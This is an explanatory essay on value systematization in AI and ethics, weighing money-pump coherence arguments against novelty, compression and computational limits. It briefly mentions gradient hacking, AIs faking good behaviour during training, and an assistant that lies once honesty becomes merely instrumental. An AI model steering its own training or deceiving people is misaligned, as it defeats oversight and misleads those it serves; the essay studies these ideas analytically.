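# Why an agent's values might become simpler: new situations, compression and limited computation, as against money pumps

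## The claim, and what "simpler values" means

Value systematization is a proposed process in which an agent comes to treat its earlier values as special cases of simpler, broader ones. The AI researcher Richard Ngo defined the term in *Value systematization* (2023). Moral philosophers have long done something similar when they look for one principle behind many duties. Ngo thinks value systematization is the most likely way for an advanced AI to end up with sweeping goals that bring it into conflict with people.

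Suppose an agent values honesty, loyalty and kindness, each for its own sake and not as a means to the others. Ngo describes one way such an agent might come to hold fewer values. Someone who cares about honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, concludes that honesty is worth having only for its effects, and begins to lie whenever lying is useful.

An agent can make its preferences consistent without making its values simpler, so the common explanation that appeals to money pumps is incomplete. In a money pump, a trader leads an agent whose preferences run in a circle through exchanges that it accepts one by one but that leave it worse off. A thinking agent will put its preferences in order to avoid this, but it can still hold thirty values, provided it has settled how much of one it will give up for another. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, points out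 that consistency is a weak requirement because one can usually get it by adding qualifications, as astronomers did when they added epicycles to the Ptolemaic model of the universe. An agent that settles a clash between honesty and loyalty by adding an exception becomes more consistent, but its values take longer to state.

Any pressure towards fewer values must come from something other than money pumps, and there are three better candidates. An agent that meets situations its values do not cover must extend them, and a general principle covers more new situations than a list does. A learner that prefers short descriptions will lean towards values it can state briefly. An agent with little time, memory and attention may find a few values easier to use than many.

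### Values, goals and strategies

Ngo defines values as concepts that an agent finds desirable in themselves, and gives happiness, freedom, respect and love as core human values. Goals are outcomes that instantiate values, such as a successful career or a place in a close community. Strategies are ways of achieving goals, and an agent typically drops them when they stop being useful. Ngo doubts that motives divide cleanly into ends and means, and uses "goal" for motives that fall between the two.

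Honesty is hard to classify. A reader of the post pointed out that someone who regards honesty as a duty will not tell one lie now for a 10% chance of avoiding twenty lies later. Telling that lie would prevent two lies on average, so a person who treated honesty as an outcome to produce would tell it. Ngo replied that honesty is a value to the extent that people care about it intrinsically, and that it can be a strategy at the same time. Because honesty can be both, systematization is hard to see from outside. An agent may keep telling the truth long after honesty has changed from a value into a strategy, and the change will show only when a lie would serve the agent better.

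### Simplicity against conservatism

The idea that values become simpler is modelled on science. Physicists came to see Newtonian mechanics as a special case of general relativity, and biologists came to see most animal behaviour as the product of traits that raise genetic fitness. General relativity is simpler than Newton's laws plus a separate correction for the orbit of Mercury, though it is hardly simpler than Newton's laws alone.

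An agent revising its values trades simplicity against keeping the values and goals it already has, which Ngo calls conservatism, much as a scientist trades simplicity against fit with the data. Utilitarianism is the clearest example. Utilitarians start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else and come to care mainly about maximizing welfare, which accounts for many of those intuitions and gives answers where a list of duties gives none. But they also have to accept conclusions that most people reject, so on Ngo's account the view attracts mainly people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. Other cases require less change to existing values, as when a person with many separate worries about harm to nature comes to think of themselves as an environmentalist, or a child who wants to win games grows into an adult who wants large achievements.

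The philosopher W. D. Ross recognized several basic kinds of duty, declined to reduce them to anything deeper, and warned against "a hastily reached simplicity".

In *Can Moral Anti-Realists Theorize?*, Zhao gives a reason for preferring simple theories that works in both science and ethics, on one condition. If two students hand in the same essay, it is far more likely that they wrote it together than separately, because students working separately would almost never produce the same essay. In the moral case, suppose there are ten kinds of act and a separate duty may or may not apply to each. That allows 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, patterns of right and wrong, only one of which matches the actual moral facts. Now suppose instead that a single feature settles every verdict, and that there are twenty candidates for that feature. That allows only twenty patterns. If one of the twenty matches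 the facts, those facts are about fifty times as likely on the single-feature theory, and anyone who did not begin with a strong bias towards many duties should now favour it. When the simple theory contradicts some intuitions, the outcome depends on how much one trusts them, and Ross trusted them a great deal.

Simplicity is evidence that values are correct only if there are moral facts. If there are none, Zhao finds no other good justification for giving simplicity much weight. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the same problem in a 2023 essay, which asks why anyone who rejects moral facts should bother with ethical theory. Statisticians dislike a curve that bends to pass through every data point, because it will predict badly. A person who does whatever seems right in each case has drawn that sort of curve through their own intuitions, but without moral facts it is not obvious what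 they have got wrong. So an explanation of why an agent's values become simpler has to rest on something about the agent or how it learns, rather than on simple values being more likely to be correct.

### Coherent, simple and broad

In the subtitle of his post, Ngo promises to explain how values become coherent, but his definition is about values becoming simpler and broader. An agent's values can have any one of these three properties without the other two.

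An agent's preferences are coherent when an observer can give every outcome a number and describe the agent as always choosing the option with the highest average number, weighted by probability. Economists call this maximizing expected utility. Values are simple when they have a short description, and broad when they apply to many situations.

- Coherent only: a collector puts an unrelated price on each of four hundred teapots and is indifferent to everything else.
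- Simple only: a child prefers red sweets to green, green to blue and blue to red, and wants nothing else.
- Broad only: a village has thousands of unconnected customs for nearly every occasion in life, and some of them rank the same options in a circle.

Philosophers often mean something different by "coherent". For Queloz, truths are coherent when they support one another, so that someone who lost one could infer it from the rest. For example, someone who knows that New York is east of San Francisco can work out that San Francisco is west of New York. The collector's prices are perfectly consistent as preferences, yet nobody could work out a missing price from the other 399. Value pluralists, who hold that there are many distinct values, doubt that values support one another as facts about geography do. If they are right, an agent facing a new kind of case may have nothing to derive the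 answer from, even if its existing preferences are perfectly consistent.

Simpler goals have some tendency to be broader. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, call a goal broadly scoped if it applies to long timeframes, large scales, wide ranges of tasks or unprecedented situations. They suggest that a learner biased towards simplicity might acquire such goals because each restriction takes extra effort to represent. For example, "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English". *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, considers a similar argument that a goal may be simpler if it gives no weight to when something happens than if it has a particular discount rate. The report treats this as a fairly weak reason to expect such goals. That caution seems right,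 because the narrower value is sometimes simpler. For an agent that valued resources in general but now earns reward only for money, it might be simpler to value only money.

### How long is a value?

Description length is the number of bits, or yes-or-no choices, that it takes to state something in a given language, so it depends on which language is used. Suppose an agent has 1,024 concepts, each with its own number. Ten bits pick out any one of them, so the agent can list honesty, loyalty and kindness in thirty bits. If "welfare" is also one of its concepts, an agent that values only welfare can state that value in ten bits, fewer than the list of three needs. If "welfare" is missing, the agent has to build the idea out of concepts it does have. If that takes forty concepts, stating the single value takes four hundred bits, far more than the list of three.

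Ngo accepts this dependence. Simplicity favours values that are simple given the concepts the agent already uses to predict the world, which is why it would be bizarre to value doing what God wants without believing in any god. The same point counts against the well-known fear that a superintelligent AI will want only to fill the universe with some tiny molecular shape. Even a superintelligence would have concepts at many scales, so "maximizing power" might be about as simple for it as any fact about molecules, and "maximizing human flourishing" perhaps not much more complex.

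Simplifying an agent's values can also make the rest of its mind more complex. The ten bits that name welfare don't specify which actions promote it, and an agent with simple values may need a more complicated set of strategies to pursue them. Ngo concedes that this casts doubt on how much simpler systematization would make an AI overall, and guesses that the answer will require a better notion of simplicity. Simplicity is also hard to measure in neural networks, because nobody writes their values down as a list. Ngo would like to measure it in a network's circuits, the parts that carry out particular computations, instead of in its raw numerical weights, but offers no way to do so.

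### Three routes to simpler values

Training could simplify an agent's values even if the agent never reflects on them. Gradient descent trains a neural network by adjusting its weights in many small steps, and networks trained this way have a well-known bias towards simple solutions. Developers often strengthen this bias with penalties on large weights. Ngo's closest example from AI is grokking, in which a network becomes dramatically better at new cases when training continues after its error on the training data has levelled off. Gradient descent is also a source of conservatism, because its small steps change the network's existing values only slowly.

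The agent could also revise its values by thinking about them. One commenter on the post could not see why it would want to. If an agent wants X, Y and Z for their own sake and discovers a simple principle W that generates all three, the commenter argued, it will use W as a shortcut but still want X, Y and Z, and will keep checking W against them. Ngo answered that X, Y and Z are rarely so definite. Someone with two conflicting duties and no procedure for choosing between them does not yet have a settled view about what to do when they conflict, and forming one means letting the duties change.

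That reply is only as strong as the agent's need to fill the gaps, and that need varies. Cueni and Queloz (2021), in *Whence the Demand for Ethical Theory?*, trace the demand for systematic values to practical needs, above all the need of people in large modern societies to check that public decisions are impartial. The strength of the demand depends on who must decide, which cases they must decide, and who must be able to understand their reasons. Someone who must settle every conceivable case consistently, for reasons anyone could understand, will need something close to a full ethical theory. The US Supreme Court needs much less, because it rules only on cases that actually arise and answers to one political community. An honest, loyal and kind agent that lives among friends could probably manage with even less.

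The remaining route combines the other two. Suppose a model reasons about how to balance honesty against kindness in an unfamiliar case and acts on its conclusion, and gradient descent then reinforces that way of balancing them. This could happen without the model intending it. Ngo also considers a model that works out which new values would best systematize its old ones and intends training to instil them, a form of what AI researchers call gradient hacking. Developers might accidentally push in the same direction. If they reward a system for accurately describing its intentions before it acts, it may come to favour intentions it can describe and justify quickly.

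Evidence about one route to simpler values may not apply to another. People who become utilitarians mostly do so through argument, so their example supports the route through reasoning but is weak evidence about gradient descent. Grokking is evidence about training rather than reasoning, since the networks that show it are not reflecting on what they want.

Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative, and thinks AIs may well systematize their values much less than humans do. Human brains have far tighter limits on size and data than artificial networks, so an AI probably needs simplicity less to reach the same level of ability. Even humans feel the urge to systematize unevenly, most strongly about morality and rarely about their taste in food.

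## A trader with circular preferences

The first money pump in the literature dates from 1955. A university has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000 a year, and the dean can also offer an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when it costs only $500 in salary, but would give up two ranks for an extra $1,000. The candidate therefore prefers full professor to associate, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson has the dean charge $20 for each exchange.

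| Trade | Candidate hands back | Candidate receives | Paid so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full professor, $5,000 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | $20 |
| 2 | Assistant professor, $6,000 | Associate professor, $5,500 | $40 |
| 3 | Associate professor, $5,500 | Full professor, $5,000 | $60 |

The candidate now holds the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can start again.

To stop this, the candidate has to rank the three contracts. Any of the six possible rankings will work, or any of the thirteen if ties are allowed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes the same money pump with pizza toppings in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), and notes that the argument gives no reason to choose one ranking over another.

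Suppose the candidate decides that each step up in rank is worth $600 a year. The full professorship is then worth $5,000 plus $1,200, or $6,200, against $6,100 for the associate post and $6,000 for the assistant post. At $400 a step, the values are $5,800, $5,900 and $6,000, and the order reverses. Neither ranking is circular, so the dean can no longer profit from the trades. The candidate still cares about both rank and pay, but now has an exchange rate between them. Ceasing to care about rank would also have worked, and would have left the candidate with only one value, but the dean's trades are no reason to do that rather than set a rate.

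### A thousand and one outcomes

Three contracts are too few to show how coherence relates to description length, so this example uses 1,001 outcomes, numbered from 0 to 1,000. One agent ranks them in a random order, with no ties. Its favourite outcome gets 1,001 points, the next gets 1,000 and so on, and the agent chooses between gambles by their average points. This agent is coherent, and nobody can pump it. But there are 1001! rankings (1,001 × 1,000 × 999 and so on down to 1), so specifying one takes log<sub>2</sub>(1001!) bits, or about 8,539. A few rankings, such as "higher numbers first", have much shorter descriptions, but fewer than one in half a million has a description even twenty shorter than 8,539 bits.

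A second agent follows a rule that fits on one line: prefer *i* to *j* if (*i* − *j*) mod 1001 is between 1 and 500, where "mod 1001" means the remainder after dividing by 1,001. If the outcomes are spaced in order around a clock face, the agent prefers each outcome to the 500 just behind it. Because 1,001 is odd, the rule settles every pair. But the agent prefers 800 to 400, 400 to 0, and 0 to 800, since −800 mod 1001 is 201. If it holds outcome 0, it will pay a cent to move to 400, another to move to 800, and a third to get back to 0. About a quarter of all possible trios form a circle like this one, and the agent has no favourite outcome because for each outcome there are 500 others it prefers.

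Coherence does limit how complicated preferences can get. If an agent had an unrelated preference about each of the 500,500 pairs of 1,001 outcomes, describing its preferences would take 500,500 bits. Describing a ranking of those outcomes would take only about 8,539 bits, but the ranking would still give each outcome a place that no general rule explains.

The second agent could become coherent and stay simple. If it cuts the circle between 1,000 and 0 and ranks higher numbers first, it reverses about a quarter of its preferences and still has a one-line rule. A random ranking would protect it from exploitation just as well but would take thousands more bits to state.

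### Foresight and exchange rates

A candidate who foresaw the dean's plan could avoid the loss in the table. At the third trade, the candidate would pay to return to the full professorship, so accepting the second trade would lead to having the full professorship and less money. The candidate likes that outcome less than the assistant post, and so stops after the first trade.

Gustafsson has a money pump that works better against people who think ahead. The candidate starts with the full professorship, and the dean asks for $20 to end the meeting there. If the candidate refuses, the dean will offer to swap the full professorship for the associate post, and if the candidate refuses again, for the assistant post. Someone who turns down all three offers keeps the full professorship without paying.

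The candidate reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would choose the assistant post over the full professorship. The second offer is therefore a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the candidate would take the associate post. That makes the first offer a choice between the full professorship less $20 and the associate post. The candidate prefers the full professorship even at that price, and so pays $20 for a contract already in hand, despite knowing in advance every offer the dean would make. With more rounds, the same method can extract over $1,000,000.

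So the fault lies in the preferences, not in ignorance or short-sightedness. Gustafsson builds pumps of this kind for three of the four conditions that together imply expected utility maximization. The three are completeness (the agent can compare any two options), transitivity (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z) and independence (mixing the same third option into two gambles does not change which is better). Gustafsson finds only something close to a money pump for the fourth, continuity, which rules out outcomes so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of them outweighs everything else.

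Yudkowsky's essay shows more directly what a coherent agent has to settle, using the example of a hospital administrator who has a budget of $100 million and cares only about saving lives. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one. If the administrator pays for the transplant and turns down the machine, reversing those decisions would save two more lives and free $900,000. An administrator who has made every such improvement will act as if they put a single dollar price on a life, apart from complications with very large purchases.

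The same reasoning applies to an agent that wants several things. Alice starts with eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples. She finishes with five apples and one orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing, however much she likes oranges. To avoid such losses, she must trade at consistent rates, such as two apples to the orange. Yudkowsky's essay then adds strawberries and plums, and the same argument applies. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the argument doesn't determine which things to value, or how much.

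Thirty values require 29 exchange rates. If naming a value takes ten bits, as before, the list takes 300 bits, and the rates add 203 more at seven bits each. An agent that had left those rates vague now has more to state than before.

### Any behaviour maximizes something

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argues in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* that we can predict almost nothing about how an agent will act from coherence alone. Define a utility function *U*(*h*, *a*), where *h* is everything that has happened so far and *a* is an action. It equals 1 if the agent would take action *a* after history *h*, and 0 if it would not. The agent scores 1 at every step, and an agent that behaved in any other way would score less. We can define such a function for any agent, so every agent maximizes some utility function, however it behaves.

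By this standard, the candidate who paid the dean $60 made no mistake, because the function assigns a point to every payment. A robot that twitches on the floor for no reason also maximizes utility. Shah was arguing against the idea that any sufficiently intelligent AI must pursue goals in the way that worries people, and the construction is a good reply to anyone who hoped to prove this idea from coherence alone.

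Shah's function also shows why a utility function shouldn't be counted as a single value. An agent can have one utility function and an enormous number of unrelated preferences. Writing down Shah's function requires specifying what the agent would do after every possible history, so the function is as long as a complete description of the agent's behaviour.

One objection to the construction is that it treats two outcomes as different whenever their histories differ in any way. The candidate could use the same trick against the dean by claiming to dislike "the full professorship less $20, when I could have kept it for free". Gustafsson replies that if people may divide outcomes as finely as they like, no series of choices will ever count as irrational, and would count two outcomes as different only if rationality does not require people to be indifferent between them.

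Yudkowsky has answered Shah with an argument about training. If developers grade a system on results, it will score worse if it trades in circles, so training is unlikely to produce an AI that values circular trades. That prediction seems right. But others in the dispute have pointed out that it relies on an extra premise, that the AI cares about outcomes, and the support for that premise comes from how developers train AIs.

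Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, accepts that an observer can find a utility function that fits any behaviour. She thinks coherence still matters because it can make some behaviour more likely without ruling anything out, and because it applies to the preferences an agent has rather than those an observer might invent.

Grace imagines an AI assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount that limits the user to evenings. The user now pays $6 and cannot attend the classes. The assistant may have wanted exactly that sequence of deals. But if it wants its user to have a good gym and more money, and weighs them differently in each comparison, it has a reason to change.

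Grace describes how the agent might change, using the example of one that has no preference about trading for a red ball at any rate between ten and fifteen blue balls. Grace expects it to settle on something like exactly twelve, and thinks it much less likely to end up wanting red squares or a ride on a dolphin. After the change, the agent wastes less and so pursues its goals more forcefully. Grace does not know how strong the pressure to change is. People have had hundreds of thousands of years to improve, yet they still break the independence condition in the Allais paradox, a well-known choice between gambles.

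Even if the pressure is strong, Grace's agent still values both red and blue balls after the change. The pressure doesn't remove exceptions either. An agent that will trade fifteen blue balls for a red one on Tuesdays, and ten on other days, is coherent and has no reason of its own to drop the exception for Tuesdays. Its owner may have a reason, because if the owner refuses to pay $13 for a red ball and the AI then buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday, together they have wasted money. That is a reason for the AI to match the owner's preferences, but doing so may not make its values simple, since the owner may have a great many values.

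Developers could also train for coherence directly. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes training language models with penalties that fall to zero exactly when some set of beliefs or preferences could explain the model's answers. The paper presents these penalties as an addition to other training signals, because coherence doesn't restrict the model's objective. Neither the collector with the four hundred teapots nor someone who cared only about money would incur a penalty.

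### Preferences with gaps

Some philosophers doubt the claim, assumed so far, that money pumps at least force agents to set exchange rates. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on the explanatory website Arbital, suggests there may be a theorem that agents whose behaviour fits no consistent ordering must be following dominated strategies. A strategy is dominated if another would leave the agent better off in some respect and worse off in none. Many writers on AI risk have treated such theorems as established.

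The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects that none of the theorems they cite amounts to this. In the best known, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an observer can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. This does not establish whether an agent that violates these conditions will lose anything. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

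Completeness is the most important condition here. *Partially rational preferences under ambiguity* (2025) notes that preferences must be complete before a utility function can represent them, and Gustafsson's arguments for the other three conditions all rely on it. It is also hard to believe that real people have complete preferences. The game theorist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms of utility theory, a remark that *An Incomplete-Preference Quantum Anscombe--Aumann Representation* (2026) quotes with approval.

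Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Suppose an agent prefers neither. If it were indifferent between them, it would prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. But many people who could not choose between the two would still have no preference after the dollar was added. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and an agent with even one such gap has incomplete preferences.

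A trader might try to exploit the gap. The agent starts with the egg and a dollar. The trader offers the album for both, and the agent accepts, since it does not prefer what it has. The trader then offers the egg back for the album but keeps the dollar. If the agent accepts again, it has lost a dollar for nothing.

But the agent doesn't have to accept. Thornley suggests that it follow a rule of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent has already given up the egg with the dollar, so it refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. It didn't prefer the egg to the album, so refusing doesn't go against its preferences. In the dean's case, by contrast, each step followed from what the candidate preferred. Thornley argues that the rule protects an agent from every money pump that exploits gaps in its preferences, provided that its definite preferences are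 transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can reason backwards from them.

Gustafsson does offer a money-pump argument for completeness. It assumes that what is rational at each point depends only on the options still available. By the second trade, the egg with its dollar is gone, but an agent following Thornley's rule still takes it into account. Whether a rational agent may do so is a hard question in decision theory. Predicting what AIs will be like does not require an answer, because an AI that keeps a record of what it has turned down can follow the rule whether or not doing so is rational.

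Yudkowsky replied that an agent with gaps will let a trader swap the two goods in whichever direction completes a circle. That is true of an agent without the rule. Yudkowsky also asked for a concrete case of a powerful agent that was incoherent but not dominated. He compared Thornley's argument to pointing out that the theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences. Thornley answered that a rock can be represented as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete. For a real case, Thornley suggested imagining an agent as capable as you like, with a gap of the egg-and-album kind.

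Another participant objected that such an agent would behave almost exactly like one that maximizes expected utility. Thornley agreed for an agent with one gap, but thought that agents with many gaps might behave quite differently. Thornley seems to be right about what the theorems prove, but none of them settles whether agents with many gaps could compete successfully with agents that have none.

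An agent with incomplete preferences need never fix its exchange rates. Grace expected the agent with the red and blue balls to settle on a price of about twelve, but under Thornley's rule it can leave the whole range from ten to fifteen open. The 2026 paper that quotes Aumann represents preferences like these with a family of utility functions, in general an infinite one. For the balls, the family would have one function for each price in the range. On the usual reading, the agent prefers one option to another only when every function ranks the first higher.

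*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that people who supply the preference data used to align AI systems generally have to choose one of the alternatives and cannot call them incomparable. A model trained on such data could acquire a full set of exchange rates without ever encountering a money pump.

### Simplicity as a separate premise

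In an online discussion of Dutch books, which are sets of bets that guarantee a loss to anyone with inconsistent beliefs, one defender of utility theory granted that the theory on its own rules out no behaviour. The participant proposed adding an assumption that highly capable agents tend to behave in ways that a *simple* utility function explains, which would be a real prediction. But the participant conceded that the usual coherence arguments did not support this assumption, and was unsure whether anyone could adapt them to do so.

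The extra assumption of simplicity counts against Shah's all-purpose utility function, which is as long as the behaviour it describes. An agent needs both coherence and simplicity to arrive at something like "higher numbers first". Coherence alone permits the random ranking of the 1,001 outcomes, which takes 8,539 bits to describe, and simplicity alone permits the one-line rule that produces circular preferences. So anyone who argues from money pumps to simple values has to defend the simplicity assumption separately.

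Money pumps might indirectly favour fewer values. Thirty values make 435 pairs, and an agent that decides separately how to trade off each pair will probably contradict itself somewhere. With three values, it would have only three pairs to get right. But it could also keep all thirty and give each a weight on a common scale, which would make all the trade-offs consistent. Exploitation can push an agent without Thornley's rule to assign these weights, but gives it no reason to reduce their number. If the agent finds thirty weights too many to remember or look up, it may well drop some of its values, but because of the memory and computation required, which would be just as great if nobody ever tried to exploit it.

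## A rule-follower whose rules conflict in a new case

An agent's values can leave it unable to decide what to do even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Suppose an assistant in a care home follows twenty rules, including keeping residents' confidences, answering relatives truthfully and protecting residents from harm. A resident confides that she has stopped taking her heart tablets, and later her son asks whether she is taking them. The assistant has never met a case like this, and none of its rules determines which of the others should take priority.

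According to Sayre-McCord's *Coherence and Models for Moral Theorizing* (1985), moral philosophers usually handle such conflicts by ranking their principles, weighting them or adding an explicit decision procedure. The assistant could also replace all twenty rules with a single principle.

| Method | What the assistant needs | Answer about the tablets |
|---|---|---|
| A priority for each pair of rules | Up to 190 entries | Keep quiet, if confidence comes above the other two rules |
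| A weight for each rule | 20 weights | Tell the son, if confidence weighs less than 8 |
| One principle: do whatever leaves residents best off | No priorities or weights | Tell the son, if he is likely to help her |

Twenty rules make 190 pairs (20 × 19 ÷ 2), and a full table of priorities has an entry for each. If the entries put confidence above both truthfulness and protection, the assistant changes the subject. It would do the same if the secret were a birthday party, because the entries ignore how much is at stake. The entries might also be circular, with confidence above truthfulness, truthfulness above protection and protection above confidence, so that no rule outranks the other two. Twenty rules make 1,140 trios, and an assistant that filled in the table by tossing a coin for each pair could expect about 285 of them to be circular. Ranking all the rules in one order removes the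 circles but still ignores the stakes.

Weights can take the stakes into account. Suppose truthfulness weighs 4 and protection 8, and the assistant judges that the tablets put protection half at stake, since the danger is real but not immediate. Telling the son then scores 4 + 4 = 8, and keeping quiet scores the weight of confidence. The assistant's past conduct may not determine that weight. It once kept a surprise party secret when a relative asked, so confidence weighs more than 4. Another time, a resident confided a plan to stop eating, which put protection fully at stake, and the assistant told a relative who asked, so confidence weighs less than 12. Weights of 6 and 10 both fit that record, but with 6 the assistant tells the son about the tablets, and with 10 it keeps quiet.

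An assistant who cares only about leaving residents best off has no rules to balance, but has to predict whether the son would help his mother or frighten her, and whether other residents would stop confiding in the staff. A single principle can still produce conflicts. Sayre-McCord points out that "always keep your promises" gives conflicting instructions to someone who has made two promises and can keep only one. Joining all twenty rules with "and" produces one principle only in name. Allegri, in *Conflicting Values and Moral Pluralism in Normative Ethics*, notes that the same conflicts may remain among the parts of a merged principle.

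### Filling a gap and changing a value

In *Value systematization*, Ngo argues that cases like this give an agent a reason to simplify its values, because separate values are underdefined. It may be unclear whether a value even applies. Ngo gives "what counts as lying?" as an example of a question that a set of separate rules can leave open, and the assistant's rules may not determine whether telling the son "You'd have to ask her" is a lie. An agent can keep its current values and accept the gaps, or it can adopt a more general value that fills them, at the risk of changing the original values a great deal.

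Ngo expects an agent's values to change when it works out what they imply, and compares this to what happened to the idea of fitness after Darwin. People before Darwin noticed that organisms seemed well fitted to their surroundings, but their idea of fitness was vague and mixed up with theology. Darwin's theory explained that idea and also changed what biologists meant by "fitness".

Some sets of values contain contradictions as well as gaps. Ngo's example is the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one person. Many people judge that it is right to pull a lever to divert the trolley and wrong to push someone onto the tracks, but also that using a lever rather than one's hands makes no moral difference. They have to give up one of these judgements or find some other difference between the cases. A common suggestion is to add a principle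 that distinguishes using a person as a means to stop the trolley, as pushing does, from causing a death as a side effect, as pulling the lever does.

Filling a gap changes values less than Ngo's argument suggests. Deciding that confidence weighs 6 commits the assistant to telling the son, and to much else in future, but it reverses nothing the assistant has done before. Adopting the single principle is a bigger change. Suppose a daughter asks whether her father enjoyed her visit, and he didn't. Under the twenty rules, the assistant would tell her the truth, because truthfulness is the only rule that bears on her question. An assistant that cares only about leaving residents best off will lie if the lie is likely to bring her back next week. Truthfulness has then become a special case of promoting welfare, which is what Ngo means by systematization. The son's question required the assistant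 to add something to its rules, but not to replace them with a single principle.

### Why adopt the general principle?

The commenter who expected an agent to use the general principle W only as a shortcut to its real values, X, Y and Z, also told Ngo that W could replace them only if the drive to systematize were itself a value. That drive would also have to be strong enough to outweigh groups of other values combined, and the commenter was unsure why training or reflection would produce it.

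The commenter had another explanation for why people's values seem to get broader. Someone who cares about Alice and Bob will find it convenient, when thinking about whole countries, to aim at a healthy economy or at people's welfare in general. People who think at this larger scale for long enough may forget that the broader aim is only a means of helping Alice and Bob and come to want it for itself, but an ideal agent never would.

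Ngo accepted much of this. An agent with a perfect model of the world could keep promoting everyone's welfare purely for the sake of Alice and Bob, and forgetfulness probably explains part of what happens in people. But Ngo thinks people systematize mainly because doing so makes their values better defined.

The commenter replied that people's values are already well enough defined for them to act. Someone with two conflicting duties hesitates and then picks one, so an observer can describe them as adding up two utility functions and choosing the action with the highest total. Ngo answered that this only shifts the problem to what numbers those functions should assign. Two rules conflict in only a small share of the situations they cover, so a person's behavior the rest of the time does little to determine the numbers needed to settle the conflicts. For example, the assistant's record fits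 a weight of either 6 or 10.

Ngo is right about that, but the same point makes it harder to explain why the agent would choose W. If the twenty rules don't determine what to do about the tablets, the assistant cannot check a general principle against them there, so the principle is more than a shortcut. But many principles fit the assistant's record equally well, such as doing what leaves residents best off, doing what residents would choose for themselves, or doing what residents and their families could agree on. The assistant needs a reason to prefer one of these to the others, and a reason to prefer any of them to a new weight.

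Ngo eventually stated two conditions under which agents will systematize. One is that they value simplicity, which Ngo thinks most agents do strongly. The other is that their ontology (the concepts they use to describe the world) is incomplete, and they want well-defined preferences over a wide range of situations. The commenter doubted that even humans strongly prefer simplicity, and pointed out that the simplest values are no values at all. An agent that prized simplicity above everything would have to stop caring about anything else, so simplicity can only be one consideration among several.

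They also disagreed about whether a new case changes a value or reveals it. Ngo described an agent that wants a particular gear in a machine to keep turning, and later comes to want whichever gear drives the piston to turn, so a replacement would do just as well. The commenter thought that if only the possibility of a swap had prompted this, the agent had learned what it already valued. That can happen, since people cannot inspect their values directly, but only if the agent was already disposed to answer one way. If the assistant's answer to the son would have depended on how tired the assistant was, or on which relative had asked a question earlier that evening, the assistant probably had no settled answer to discover.

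Sometimes the assistant had the general principle from the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* distinguishes the view that there are many basic values, with no single value that subsumes the rest, from forms of pluralism that apply only at a less basic level. If the assistant follows all twenty rules only because they are good for residents, the rules were strategies, not values, and it gives up nothing by treating them as strategies.

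### Exceptions, and what chess players learn

In the comment thread *Morality seems like the domain where humans have the strongest instinct*, another participant argued that an agent could settle a conflict by adding a special case in which rule X wins over rule Y. The participant pictured each rule as a region in the space of possible situations. When the assistant decides that protection wins in the case of the tablets, the boundary of the confidence rule moves a little. On this view, as on Ngo's, extending a value changes it, but the value becomes more complicated instead of simpler.

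The participant thought that skills develop in this way, and quoted the chess player Josh Waitzkin on learning the game. A beginner learns a fixed value for each piece. With experience, the player finds that these values depend on the rest of the position. Rooks, for example, work better with bishops than with knights, while a queen tends to do better with a knight than with a bishop. Later the player learns exceptions to the principles, then principles about the exceptions, until all of this is familiar enough to see at a glance. If moral judgement is a skill like this, people who meet many new cases will end up with finer distinctions, not fewer principles.

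Someone countered that chess does have a single overriding aim, winning. The participant replied that this doesn't affect how people learn, because a learner can adjust to the feeling that something turned out badly just as well as to a lost game. That seems fair as an account of learning. But on Ngo's definitions, Waitzkin's lessons about knights and bishops were strategies, and the value they served stayed as simple as before. So chess is good evidence that strategies become more complicated with experience, but weaker evidence that values do. It supports the objection only if moral rules are not themselves strategies for some further end, which is part of what the two sides dispute.

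Exceptions also vary in how much they cover. An exception for secrets about heart tablets won't help the assistant when another resident stops taking insulin. An exception for all medicines would cover that case, and one for anything that endangers a resident's health would cover many more. An assistant who makes narrow exceptions will keep meeting cases they don't cover, and each new exception makes the rules longer to state, whereas one who makes wide exceptions is already partway to a general principle. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Sayre-McCord quotes, also pointed out that a moral rule may seem self-evident when someone first states it, but much less so after they add the qualifications it needs to avoid conflicts.

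The assistant might add nothing to the rules. Another commenter asked Ngo why people shouldn't go with whichever value feels stronger in the moment, as they often do. That method gives an answer in every new case, but the assistant may treat two families differently for no reason, which matters more if the families compare how they were treated.

### Can people learn a morality that has no principles?

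In philosophy's version of this dispute, particularists such as Jonathan Dancy deny that moral judgement depends on general principles, because a feature that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or against it, in another. In Dancy's example, having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them, but it is no reason at all if the borrower learns that the lender stole the book from a library.

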